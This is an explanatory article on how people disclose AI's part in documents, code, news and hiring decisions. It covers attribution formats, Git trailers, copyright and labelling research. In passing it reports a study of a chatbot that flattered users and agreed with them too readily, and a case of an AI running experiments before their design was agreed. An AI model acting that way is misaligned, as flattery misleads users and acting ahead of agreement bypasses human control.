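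A DAISY-style statement, adapted from academic papers to an office, could read:

> I used a chatbot for a small part of the ideas (one of the four reasons) and for most of the writing (drafting and rewording). I gave it my reasons for closing the warehouse. I reviewed everything it produced and am responsible for the memo. AI is not an author.

| Format | What the director learns | What stays hidden |
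|---|---|---|
| IBM's toolkit | AI did most of the work, and a person approved it | That the proposal and three of the reasons were the manager's |
| Faceted model, whole memo | AI affected the argument as well as the wording | Which reason came from AI, and what the codes mean without a key |
| DAISY-style | AI wrote most of the text and supplied one reason | Which reason it was, and that a planner tested it |

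The manager could fix much of this by giving the reason in DAISY's notes, rating each paragraph separately in the faceted model, or adding a sentence to IBM's statement. But none of these formats prompts her for the fact the director most needs, which is how the company knows that the other warehouse can reach every customer by the next day.

Writing from her own record, she could tell the director more in fewer words:

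> The proposal is mine. A chatbot wrote the text from my points and suggested the next-day delivery argument, which our transport planner tested on last month's orders. I checked the other figures.

This statement contains no percentages, version number or code. A standard format is better for a journal that wants the tool's name, or for a researcher who wants to compare thousands of disclosures by computer. The manager can keep the tool's name in her record.

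Researchers tested *CreditMap*, a system for logging contributions in research done with AI, on 250 questions about who did what, to which they knew the answers. The full log was enough to answer 94% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for a version that listed only roles, 18% for the standard CRediT roles, and none for a yes-or-no disclosure. The log's designers ran the comparison, so the exact gaps may overstate its advantage.

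Readers may learn more about a longer collaboration from a few turning points than from a complete log. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a "dialog report" that quotes the decisive exchange at each turning point and lists the human and AI contributions side by side. The report deliberately gives no overall figure for the AI's share. It can also reveal faults that don't show in the finished work, such as an AI running experiments before anyone had agreed on their design.

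Even a short statement can be specific about an AI's ideas. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) reports a study carried out largely by an automated pipeline. Its attribution section lists four corrections from AI reviewers and explains that the human author chose the questions, approved the designs and decided which of the reviewers' recommendations to adopt. The author accepts responsibility for every claim.

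### Software and commit trailers

Programmers can disclose AI's part in each change as they make it. Many projects store their code in Git, a system that saves each set of changes as a "commit" with a short message. The message can end with trailers, lines in a fixed format that software can search.

A `Signed-off-by` trailer names a person who certifies the right to submit the code. `Co-authored-by` names another contributor, and some coding assistants add themselves there automatically. `Assisted-by` discloses that someone used a tool without listing it as an author.

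The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, separates disclosure of AI use from responsibility for the code. Its rules for AI coding assistants forbid AI agents to add a `Signed-off-by` line, because only a person can legally certify the origin of the code. The person who submits the change must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the license and take full responsibility for it. An `Assisted-by` line should name the agent, the model version and any specialized analysis tools, but not ordinary tools such as text editors.

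This is close to what the journals do, since a person is responsible for the work and a separate line records the AI. `Co-authored-by` blurs that distinction by listing the AI in the same field as human colleagues.

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, adopted a stricter policy. In April 2024 its council banned contributions created with the help of AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. A ban spares reviewers from judging AI-written code, but contributors who disclose AI use will have their changes rejected. Like the freelancers whose clients banned AI, anyone who breaks the rule has a strong reason to hide it.

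Trailers have an advantage over a statement at the end of a project, because a programmer adds them while the work is fresh and they stay attached to the change. But an `Assisted-by` line on a 500-line commit does not show whether the AI wrote every line or found one bug, so the programmer should explain what the AI did in the message above it.

They also depend on programmers using them. IBM's developers were supposed to tag code written with the company's assistant, but IBM Research found them reluctant, in some cases because they would be embarrassed in front of their peers. Do and colleagues cite research showing that developers' willingness to disclose AI use also varies with how autonomously the tool works. An assistant that adds the line automatically avoids the problem of reluctance for code it commits, but not for code that someone copies from a chatbot.

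### What copyright applicants must disclose

In the United States, an author also has a legal reason to separate human from AI work. Copyright in a new work does not require registration, but the owner of an American work generally has to apply to register it before suing anyone for copying. Since March 2023, the US Copyright Office has required applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial. They must briefly describe the human author's contribution and exclude the AI-generated parts from the claim, and they may not name the AI as an author. An applicant who fails to disclose such material risks losing the registration.

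The U.S. Copyright Office protects only the human parts of a mixed work. In a January 2025 report, it accepted that people can use AI as an aid without losing protection, and that they can claim their own changes to AI output or their creative arrangement of it. It also concluded that prompts alone generally do not give a person enough control over the result.

The manager's copyright claim in the warehouse memo would be small. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, so it would cover neither her three reasons nor the chatbot's fourth. Before the rewording, she could have claimed the 300 words she wrote. After it, she could probably claim only the parts of her own expression that were still recognizable. That loss is harmless for an internal memo, but a company that asks a chatbot to polish a training manual it hopes to sell could lose valuable copyright protection.

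The same work can therefore need quite different disclosures for different readers. The director wants to know about AI's part in the delivery argument and does not care about its part in the word choice. The Copyright Office wants to know about AI's part in the wording, and the fourth reason is irrelevant to the Office.

US courts have ruled that an AI cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in an image, listing his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against him, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

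Thaler's case left open how much a person must contribute when AI produces the expression. Jason Allen raised that question with an image he made in Midjourney, an AI image generator, using what he described as hundreds of prompts. The Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts, and he sued in 2024. Kamper et al. (2025) argue that the Office's distinction between AI as a tool and AI as a creator fails in cases like his, where a person's creative intent guides what the AI makes.

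Copyright rules differ in other countries. He and colleagues note that two Chinese court decisions allowed copyright in AI-generated content that counts as an original intellectual achievement, and that UK law has protected computer-generated works by assigning them to whoever made the arrangements needed to create them. A company that publishes in several countries should therefore keep a record of who wrote what, even where its readers need only a one-sentence disclosure.

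## Choosing the form and place of a disclosure

The operations manager now has three sentences about AI's part in her warehouse memo. She could put them under the title, at the bottom, beside the paragraph on delivery times, or behind an icon that the director might not click.

*Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* describes two workshops held in December 2023 and January 2024, while the EU's duty to disclose was still a draft. Sixteen people, mostly computer scientists, listed 149 distinct questions that the draft left open, under the headings who, what, when, where, why and how. Many concerned decisions of this kind, such as whether a website should disclose AI in its terms of service, on every piece of content or on every element, whether the disclosure should come before or after the content, and how to inform people without overloading them. The participants did not answer the questions,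 and they had the media in mind more than offices. The final AI Act settles a few of the questions, mainly about timing.

For a piece of work, the design questions come down to six choices.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Who sees it | The people doing the work, their colleagues, outside readers |
| When | During drafting, before reading, after reading, on request |
| Where | At the top, at the foot, beside the passage, on a separate page |
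| How much detail | A yes or no, a sentence, a paragraph, a full record |
| What form | Text, icon, color, timeline, speech |
| How long it stays | Until someone reviews the work, until publication, permanently |

### What workplace products do now

He and Do (2025), in *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases*, interviewed 12 people who manage, design or build AI products at one large multinational company. Customers use these products to make code, online courses, charts, data tables and other things together with AI. The products handle disclosure in very different ways.

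| What the product shows | Where He and Do found it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A general tag, such as "assisted by" and the tool's name | Code assistants, a course-creation tool | The words are the same whatever the AI did |
| A colored dot on each entry in a table | A data management tool | Only the table's authors see the dots, and only before publication |
| Color on the entries that AI filled in | An insurance data assistant | The color disappears when a person reviews or changes the entry |
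| Nothing on the content itself | A chatbot, a charting tool, a productivity assistant | Readers can't tell that AI took part |

The dots are the most informative of these. One color marks values the tool entered automatically because the AI was confident enough, another marks values a person must review because the AI was less confident, and a third marks values a person has approved.

The products differ this much even though everyone interviewed worked for the same company, which has a single body overseeing AI. Only some teams knew of legal requirements. One person reasoned that if there were a requirement, the team would already be acting on it. The interviews took place before the EU's disclosure duties applied, so some of these products may have changed since.

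A product manager for the course tool guessed that students would not care whether AI wrote the material. The data tool's team asked its users, who wanted the name of an entry's last reviewer so they could take questions to that person. None of the four approaches provides that name.

### Who sees it, and when

The data tool's designers remove the dots on publication to avoid overloading the table. Authors need the dots most, since they have to find the entries that nobody has reviewed. But without the dots, readers cannot tell which values a person has checked.

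A disclosure works better when it gives each audience information it can act on. If an operations manager uses a chatbot to help draft a memo, she and her colleagues need to see which passages came from the chatbot while they edit. The director needs to know what someone has checked. If the company publishes a version for customers, they mostly need someone to contact about mistakes.

Readers disagree about when they want to see a disclosure. In the experiment in *More Human or More AI?*, 15 of the 32 participants wanted it before a news article and 11 preferred it at the end, where it would not distract them. At work, the timing should depend on whether the reader has to act. A director who ought to question a figure needs to know that before relying on it. Waiting until the end may not protect the writer's reputation either. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-made art, cites evidence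 that people who first judge a work without knowing that AI made it lower their opinion when they find out.

### Where readers will notice it

The best evidence on placement comes from *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, in which Trusting News, an organization that advises journalists, reports two large experiments it ran with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota. In one, 2,008 people saw real news stories with the same disclosure in different positions. More than 80% noticed it at the bottom of the article or in a sidebar. When they had to hover over a label to see it, 44% noticed it, and only 26% did for stories that AI had translated.

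Hovering also failed for nine of the 32 participants in *More Human or More AI?*, who never discovered that it revealed more information in one of the designs. They were rating disclosures in a laboratory, so busy colleagues would probably miss the information more often.

A fact that should change what the reader does should be visible without hovering or clicking, though either is fine for extra detail. Trusting News suggests that a disclosure people have to click on may be a good compromise, because it gives them the openness they ask for without drawing unwanted attention to AI. That is a weak argument for hiding anything important, because a disclosure that preserves trust by going mostly unread has not informed most readers.

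### How much detail to give

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested whether longer disclosures reduce readers' trust in news outlets. They recruited 40 people on a research campus and had ChatGPT produce lightly edited and largely AI-written versions of six real articles, three on politics and three on lifestyle.

Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. In two further sessions, one group read articles with a one-line disclosure at the top and the other read articles with a detailed one. For the largely AI-written articles, the one-line disclosure was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed one listed what the AI had drafted, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

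After each article, readers rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, for up to 15 points in total. They could also spend a token to see the article's source. After each session, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| Result | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles, out of 15 | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles, out of 15 | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
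| Articles whose source readers checked | 30.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50.0% | 43.8% | 27.8% |

The one-line disclosure did almost no harm. The detailed one caused a statistically significant drop in trust in lifestyle articles but had no effect on political articles, where the researchers had expected the larger drop. The overall fall in subscriptions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but it was significant for the largely AI-written articles, where only 22.2% would subscribe. Readers checked more sources when they saw either disclosure, but this isn't clear evidence of distrust, because they gave interest in the topic as their reason more often than trust.

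These results are not enough to conclude that detail is bad. Everyone had the session without disclosures first, so fatigue or getting used to the tokens could explain some of the differences. The researchers also excluded six people who had not noticed or read a disclosure, even though the instructions told them to, so the results apply only to the 34 who had.

The long and short versions also differed in content. For the lightly edited articles, the short one mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process". The long one listed content structuring, language refinement and fact-check suggestions, and praised the outlet's commitment to responsible innovation. Its readers saw more AI use and more public relations, and either could have put them off.

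The other Trusting News experiment points the opposite way. Its 3,995 participants read a story with no label, a label stating that no AI was used, or one of four labels disclosing AI use. The shortest disclosure stated only that AI was used. Each longer one added a detail, first how AI was used, then that a person had reviewed the result, then why AI was used. Readers were most confident in the outlet when the story had no label or a label stating that no AI was used. Among the AI disclosures, though, confidence and comfort rose with each added detail, and readers were more likely to notice the longer labels. The benefit was greatest among people who generally trust the news.

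This experiment had a hundred times as many participants and changed one element at a time, so it deserves more weight on whether extra detail reassures people. But it measured survey answers, not whether people would subscribe. The kind of detail probably matters more than the amount. Readers wanted to know how and why the outlet used AI and what people had checked, which is similar to what the Microsoft workers wanted from their colleagues.

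Very short disclosures may also have a drawback that readers don't report. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues tracked the eyes of what appear to be the same 34 readers. With a one-line disclosure, readers' gaze rested longer and jumped around more than with no disclosure or a detailed one. The researchers suggest that a brief label leaves readers with a question, so they search the article for signs of AI. This is plausible, but the researchers measured gaze across the whole page, so they can't show what readers were looking for. Pupil size and readers' ratings of their own effort did not differ.

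When asked directly, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the detailed disclosure and 11 the short one. Eight of those 11 suggested a short label that opens into a fuller account, which designers call detail on demand. This format would suit both groups, as long as the short label makes sense to readers who never open it.

### Text, timeline or chatbot

A disclosure's format can also change what people believe about who did the work. For *More Human or More AI?*, ten designers and design researchers sketched 69 ways to show how a journalist and an AI had shared the work on an article, four of which were built.

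| Format | What readers see | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual disclosure | A short paragraph on what the AI and the journalist did | Familiar and short | Worst at showing the steps; one reader thought it looked "like a legal disclaimer" |
| Role-based timeline | Icons of a person and a robot, in the order they worked | Clear at a glance | Overstated AI's part in mostly human articles |
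| Task-based timeline | Five stages from idea to publication, with details on hovering | Readers most often ranked it first | Nine people missed the hidden details |
| Chatbot | A menu of questions about how the article came about | The most in-depth information | The hardest to understand, and the slowest |

Each of the 32 participants saw every format four times, twice with articles that ChatGPT had written from a headline and twice with articles for which it had only supplied the headline and adjusted the style. In a little under three-quarters of their answers, they correctly identified whether a person or AI had done most of the work.

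Readers' mistakes depended on the disclosure format. When a person had written most of the article, the odds of a reader attributing a larger part to AI were 3.5 to 5 times as high with the role-based timeline as with the other formats. When AI had written most of it, the task-based timeline seemed to lead readers to attribute more of the work to people, but this effect is less certain because the confidence intervals include no effect.

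The first effect probably happens because every step gets an icon of the same size. One reader thought the role-based timeline suggested an even split until you read the captions. A timeline of the warehouse memo would have the same problem. The manager gave her reasons, the chatbot drafted, the manager edited, a planner tested the delivery claim, the chatbot reworded everything and the manager reread it. That makes four human icons and two robots, so the memo would look about one-third AI, although the chatbot produced all the final wording but only one of the four reasons. Timelines show the order of events well, but readers shouldn't have to infer amounts from them.

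The experiment used two low-stakes news stories and placed the disclosure below each article, along with questions about it. The results therefore show how people interpret a disclosure they are studying, but give little idea of whether they would look at one on an ordinary working day.

### Whether it stays after a person has reviewed the work

In two of the products that He and Do examined, the sign of AI's part disappears once a user has dealt with the entry. The reasoning is that people come to feel they own content they have reviewed or revised, and one designer doubted that it still made sense to credit the AI. But in the data management tool, any edit removes the sign. If a clerk fixes a comma in an AI-written description, the color marking it disappears, and the next reader sees what looks like a human entry even if the clerk never checked the facts.

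Removing the sign also hides where the entry came from. *More Human or More AI?* cites research that found news readers still want to know an article's origin after an editor has reviewed it. The label on a reviewed entry could therefore change instead of disappearing, for example from "Filled in by AI, not checked" to "Filled in by AI, checked by M. Osei on May 4". The new label takes little room and includes the reviewer's name, which users asked for. It should return to "not checked" if AI changes the entry again.

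A sign that AI was used can be dropped from trivial text, such as a reworded sentence in a routine email, but it is worth keeping on figures, claims and summaries that people will rely on later.

### "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted"

The phrase "AI-generated" leads many readers to assume that no person was involved. Prajod and colleagues summarize an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which this label made people rate headlines as less accurate and share them less readily, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research in which people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI".

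Readers respond to finer distinctions when a disclosure makes them. In a study of research abstracts with different disclosures, reported in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), people rated human-written, AI-edited abstracts as the clearest and gave fully AI-written ones the lowest scores for quality and trust. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that readers can't detect AI's involvement unaided, and warns platforms not to treat grammar correction and full generation as equivalent.

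"AI-assisted" is gentler, but it covers everything from a corrected comma to a report drafted from notes. Writers who fear losing credit are likely to choose it. One of He and Do's interviewees was planning three tags, with "AI-assisted" for work that doesn't show in the final product, such as grammar checks and summaries. An unchecked summary would then carry the same tag as a grammar check.

Disclosures that use verbs are much harder to misread than those that use adjectives, and nearly as short. Examples are "AI corrected the grammar", "AI drafted this from my notes" and "AI summarized the comments".

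A disclosure can also cover how the content might mislead readers, as well as how it was made. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that on social media both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but warnings of possible harm were better at discouraging people from sharing them. In an office, "Nobody has checked these figures" is more useful to a reader than "AI-generated" because it suggests what to do next.

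Even a well-worded label has limited effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users and agreed with them too readily. A plain AI label did not change people's opinion of the chatbot or how much its advice swayed them. Labels describing its flattery lowered people's opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its influence.

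### Labels that people stop seeing

People stop noticing warnings that rarely tell them anything new. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI tools often attach the same disclaimer to every output, whatever the topic, the risk or the AI's confidence, so users come to treat it as background text. A product manager interviewed by He and Do expected users to do the same with a code assistant's tag, which never changes. Some readers interviewed by Prajod and colleagues compared detailed disclosures to the cookie notices they accept without reading.

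This risk, called label fatigue, is well known from other kinds of warning. The experiments on AI disclosures described here lasted about an hour or less, so they can't show how a team would treat a label after six months.

An employer can still take precautions, such as using one label for a whole document instead of one on every paragraph, leaving trivial uses unlabeled, and keeping the most noticeable signs for work that needs checking. If yellow always means that nobody has checked the work, readers have a reason to keep paying attention to it.

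### What people read into a missing label

Cutting back on labels creates a different problem, which *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes as the implied truth effect. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after somebody explains the labeling policy to them.

Something similar happens with AI labels on images. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study of claims shown with pictures, in which labeling the AI images made people doubt the claims that went with them, whether those were false or true. The labels also made people readier to believe a false claim if a person had made its picture. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), on how social media platforms label AI content, lists research suggesting that labels can also increase belief in misleading AI content that isn't labeled. *Beauty Is Human* found that without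 labels, people tend to credit works they like to humans, whether or not a human made them.

Most of this research concerns images and posts from strangers. But if only half the managers label their AI-assisted reports, a promotion committee could easily assume the unlabeled reports are careful human work. It would then question the honest managers harder than those who didn't disclose their use of AI.

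Leaving out a label sometimes makes people suspicious. In the study of abstracts, people who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text had come from, and a disclosure settled the question. Whether silence reassures people or makes them suspicious probably depends on what they expect. In an experiment with Airbnb profiles, which *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* also describes, attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI writing.

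A simple remedy is to give every important document the same disclosure field and require an answer, even if the answer is "No AI used". An empty field then means somebody forgot to fill it in. People can still give false answers, but they can no longer mislead readers just by leaving the disclosure out.

### Forms for different kinds of work

Most of the experiments used news articles or images, so the suggestions below for calls, meeting summaries and agents' messages are extrapolations.

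| Kind of work | Workable form | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A line at the top, and a note beside any claim that came from AI | Someone copies a paragraph into another document without the note |
| Image or video | A caption or icon on the image itself, or a notice before the video starts | The notice is only on the web page, so a downloaded copy lacks it |
| Voice call | A spoken sentence before anything else | The sentence comes after a long recorded greeting, when callers have stopped listening |
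| Code | One note for each set of changes | A tag on every line |
| Spreadsheet | Color on unchecked cells, and a column with the checker's name | The color disappears after a trivial edit |
| Meeting summary | A heading that names who corrected it, if anyone did | Everyone assumes that somebody else checked it |
| Agent's message | A first line stating that AI sent it and for whom | The notice is in the signature, below the request |

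Documents lose their disclosures mainly when people copy the text. The writing app iA Writer, which He and Do describe, lets people mark pasted text as AI-generated and then displays it in gray. This helps during drafting, but a colleague who receives the text in an email doesn't see the gray. The chatbot team in the interviews chose to let users copy text without a watermark, because removing one would have added a step. He and Do recommend letting people choose whether to copy the tag with the text. A company could make copying the tag the default for important documents. Metadata attached to an image file can record its origin after downloading, but viewers don't normally see it.

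A listener on a voice call can't look back at a written notice, so the disclosure should be a short sentence at the start, repeated if an AI takes over from a person partway through. Companies have a commercial reason to delay disclosure. *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* cites a field experiment with sales chatbots in which customers who learned of the AI before the conversation were over 79% less likely to buy.

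Too much disclosure can backfire. One coding assistant discussed in He and Do's interviews tagged every piece of AI-generated code, including single lines, and its users were "really irritated" by the space the tags took up. A note on the whole change, like the commit trailers that many programmers already use, avoids the clutter.

Disclosure in a spreadsheet should identify individual cells, because one wrong number can affect every total that uses it. The checker's name should be in a column as well as in a comment or color, since comments and colors are easily lost when someone exports the data.

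Meeting summaries are risky because they can attribute decisions and promises to people. An AI might turn "we could look at closing in June" into a decision to close in June. A heading such as "AI summary, corrected by the chair" would be enough for most of the text, but each person named in the list of actions should confirm the ones assigned to them. If nobody has corrected the summary, the heading should be something like "AI summary, not corrected".

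The reader of an agent's message may have to reply to it or act on it, so the first line should also name a person to contact, for example: "This is an AI agent ordering for Hartley Foods. For questions, call Priya Nair." The reader can then confirm an unusual order before shipping anything.

### A shared report in three layers

Suppose the director likes the warehouse memo and asks for a full report for the board. The operations manager writes the proposal with the chatbot's help. A finance analyst builds a table of 120 costs and has AI read 40 of them from scanned invoices. A colleague in HR asks AI to summarize 60 comments from warehouse staff. The manager writes a section on alternatives without AI.

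The first layer is a note under the title that everyone can see without clicking:

> AI drafted section 1, read some of the costs in section 2 from invoices, and summarized the staff comments in section 3. People have checked the costs and the delivery times. Nobody has compared the summary with the original comments.

The note ends with the fact that should most affect how the board uses the report.

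The second layer opens from the note, and each section also links to its own row.

| Section | What AI did | Who checked it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Drafted the text and suggested the argument about next-day delivery | The transport planner tested the delivery claim on last month's orders, and the manager checked the rest |
| 2. Costs | Read 40 of the 120 figures from invoices | The finance analyst compared all 40 with the invoices |
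| 3. Staff comments | Summarized 60 comments | Nobody yet |
| 4. Alternatives | Nothing | Not needed for AI use |

The form in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* lists activities, but a row for each section suits a shared report better, because one person can fill in each row. Section 4 has a row so that nobody has to guess what a blank means.

The third layer is the record behind the report, which includes the invoices, the original staff comments, earlier drafts and the passages AI supplied. The authors keep it and show it to people with a reason to look, such as an auditor or a board member who disputes a figure. The comments may need extra protection, because warehouse workers may have written things they would not want the whole board to read.

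While the team is working, the 40 AI-read cells are highlighted in yellow. As the analyst checks each one, her name beside the figure replaces the highlighting. If somebody later has AI update the costs, the changed cells turn yellow again. In the printed version, the second layer becomes a page at the back because readers can't click through to it.

A board member who reads only the first note would know to treat section 3 with caution, and could ask HR to read the comments before the vote. If the HR colleague then adds six complaints about the move that the summary left out, somebody has to update the note under the title as well as the table. Otherwise the board will discount a section that a person has now checked.

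## Telling workers and applicants about AI in decisions that affect them

A board member who doubts a figure in the warehouse report can question the people who wrote it, but a job applicant ranked by software usually doesn't know about the ranking and can't question it until the employer mentions it.

Employers can owe workers and applicants notice that AI is in use, an explanation of a particular decision, and a layoff disclosure stating that AI was a reason for cutting jobs. Dana's company would owe a layoff disclosure in some places if it later dismissed many of its claims handlers because software could do their work. Different laws govern these disclosures, and an employer can comply with one law while breaking another.

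### Laws that require a notice

The laws on notice differ mainly in how much influence the software must have before an employer has to mention it.

| Law | Applies from | What triggers the duty | What the employer must tell people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 2018 | A decision with serious effects, made solely by automated means | That this happens, the logic involved and the likely consequences |
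| EU AI Act, Article 26 | December 2, 2027 | Use of a "high-risk" system, such as one that filters job applications | That they will be subject to it |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 2023 | A score or ranking that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgment in hiring or promotion | That the employer will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | January 1, 2026 | Use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and similar decisions | That the employer is using AI for this |
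| California privacy rules on automated decisions | January 1, 2027 | Software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | Its purpose, how it works, and the rights to opt out and to get access to information |
| Colorado's revised AI act | January 1, 2027 | Software that materially influences an important decision, including one about a job | That the employer uses it and, after an unfavorable decision, what part it played |
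| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | October 1, 2027 | Software that is a "substantial factor" in the decision | Six items, described below |

The AI Act's "high-risk" category includes most software that evaluates applicants or influences promotion and dismissal. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Article 26(11) requires employers to notify anyone about whom the system makes or helps make decisions, including outside applicants. The amended Article 113 postpones the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

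Illinois has the lowest threshold for notice and requires employers to disclose the least. Its law requires notice whenever an employer uses AI for one of the listed purposes, however small AI's part. Recruitment is one of those purposes, but the law requires notice to "an employee", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers outside applicants.

New York City's rules define "substantially" narrowly. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions that people reached by other means. The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or a disability accommodation, but the employer does not have to offer another process.

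Connecticut's notice is the most detailed. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), an employer must state in writing, before the decision:

- that it uses the technology
- the technology's purpose and the kind of decision
- the product's trade name
- the categories of personal data it will analyze, and how it will assess them
- where those data come from
- how to contact the employer

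An employer may leave a trade secret out of the notice but must tell the person that it is withholding something and on what basis. The software's developer must give the employer the information it needs for the notice. Separately, tools that applicants or employees deal with directly, such as an interview chatbot, must be identified as AI unless that is obvious.

The act excludes decisions about scheduling, productivity monitoring, and health and safety. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software would get no notice, though her shifts may affect her life more than a training course, which the act does cover. Newsweek's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes the act as in effect since October 2026. That is correct for its layoff provision, but the notices to individuals begin a year later.

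Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before its main duties took effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* groups the new version with Connecticut's law because both focus on notice and, unlike New York City's law, don't require bias audits.

### Explaining one decision

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. People subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

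Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have clarified this right. Both concerned credit checks, but the reasoning applies to jobs as well.

The SCHUFA case (2023) concerned the word "solely". A German lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it replied that its methods were secret and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A company that buys ranking software and defers to it has the same problem as the lender.

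The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

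Dana's employer could follow that ruling with a sentence such as "If you had closed 12 more cases in the spring, the software would have ranked you third." She could check the number of cases and object that she spent part of the spring training new colleagues.

Whether she is entitled to that sentence under Article 22 depends on how strongly the committee relied on the ranking. Even if the committee relied on it only a little, she can ask for a copy of her personal data, which includes her rank.

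Article 86 of the AI Act would suit her better, because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if they are not fully automated. It gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

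It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It is outside the part of the act that the EU postponed, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says the amendments do not change the dates of other obligations. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2, 2027. An employer could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until then, and no court has settled the matter. A cautious employer would answer requests under Article 86 now, since the GDPR may require an answer anyway.

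California's new law on discipline and dismissal, Senate Bill 947, requires something between notice and explanation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the law takes effect on July 1, 2027, and bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on software must have a person corroborate the result and must give the employee a separate written notice with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software, that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, whom to contact, and that retaliation is illegal.

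None of those four items is a reason for the decision. The employer must describe the data it used about an employee only if the employee asks. The human check may also be weak, because the reviewer can corroborate the software's output with the same data that produced it. If the software counted a week of sick leave as absence, a reviewer who looks only at the attendance file will find the same absence there.

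SB 947 does not cover hiring or promotion, so it would not help Dana. California's privacy rules do cover promotion, and they let people ask how the software reached its result in their case. Colorado's revised act also lets people correct wrong data and ask for human review after an unfavorable decision.

### When software "assists" and when it decides

Suppose 400 people apply for one job. Software ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 40 applications and interviews 8 people, and a manager hires one. The company tells the other applicants that "a human made the decision".

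That is true for 39 of the 399 people it rejected. The recruiter read their applications and could have chosen differently, but nobody read the other 360. A person decided to stop at 40, but the software determined which 40, so its ranking decided the outcome for everyone else.

The same software therefore helped the recruiter decide on some applicants and decided on others itself. The table shows how the laws' tests apply to the 360 and to the 32 whose applications the recruiter read but who got no interview.

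| Test | 360 nobody read | 32 read, not interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: the employer uses AI | Met | Met |
| Connecticut: the ranking "meaningfully alters the outcome" | Met | Arguable |
| New York City: the score counts alone or more than anything else | Met | Met only if the rank outweighed what the recruiter read |
| California privacy rules: no real human involvement | Met | Not met if the recruiter understood the ranking, considered other information and could overrule it |
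| GDPR: solely automated | Met | Met only if the recruiter drew strongly on the rank |

Lawmakers have argued for years over how large a part AI must play in a decision before the law covers it. Colorado's 2024 act covered systems that merely "assist" in a decision. A Connecticut bill, *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), would have covered any process that "assists in making" a decision. The act Connecticut did pass covers software only if it meaningfully alters the outcome.

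A disclosure rule that covers any tool that "assists" a decision is too broad, because it would include a search box in the applicant database. But if the rule covered only full automation, an employer could avoid it by having someone click "approve" on every decision. California's privacy rules address this by defining human involvement to require that the person know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

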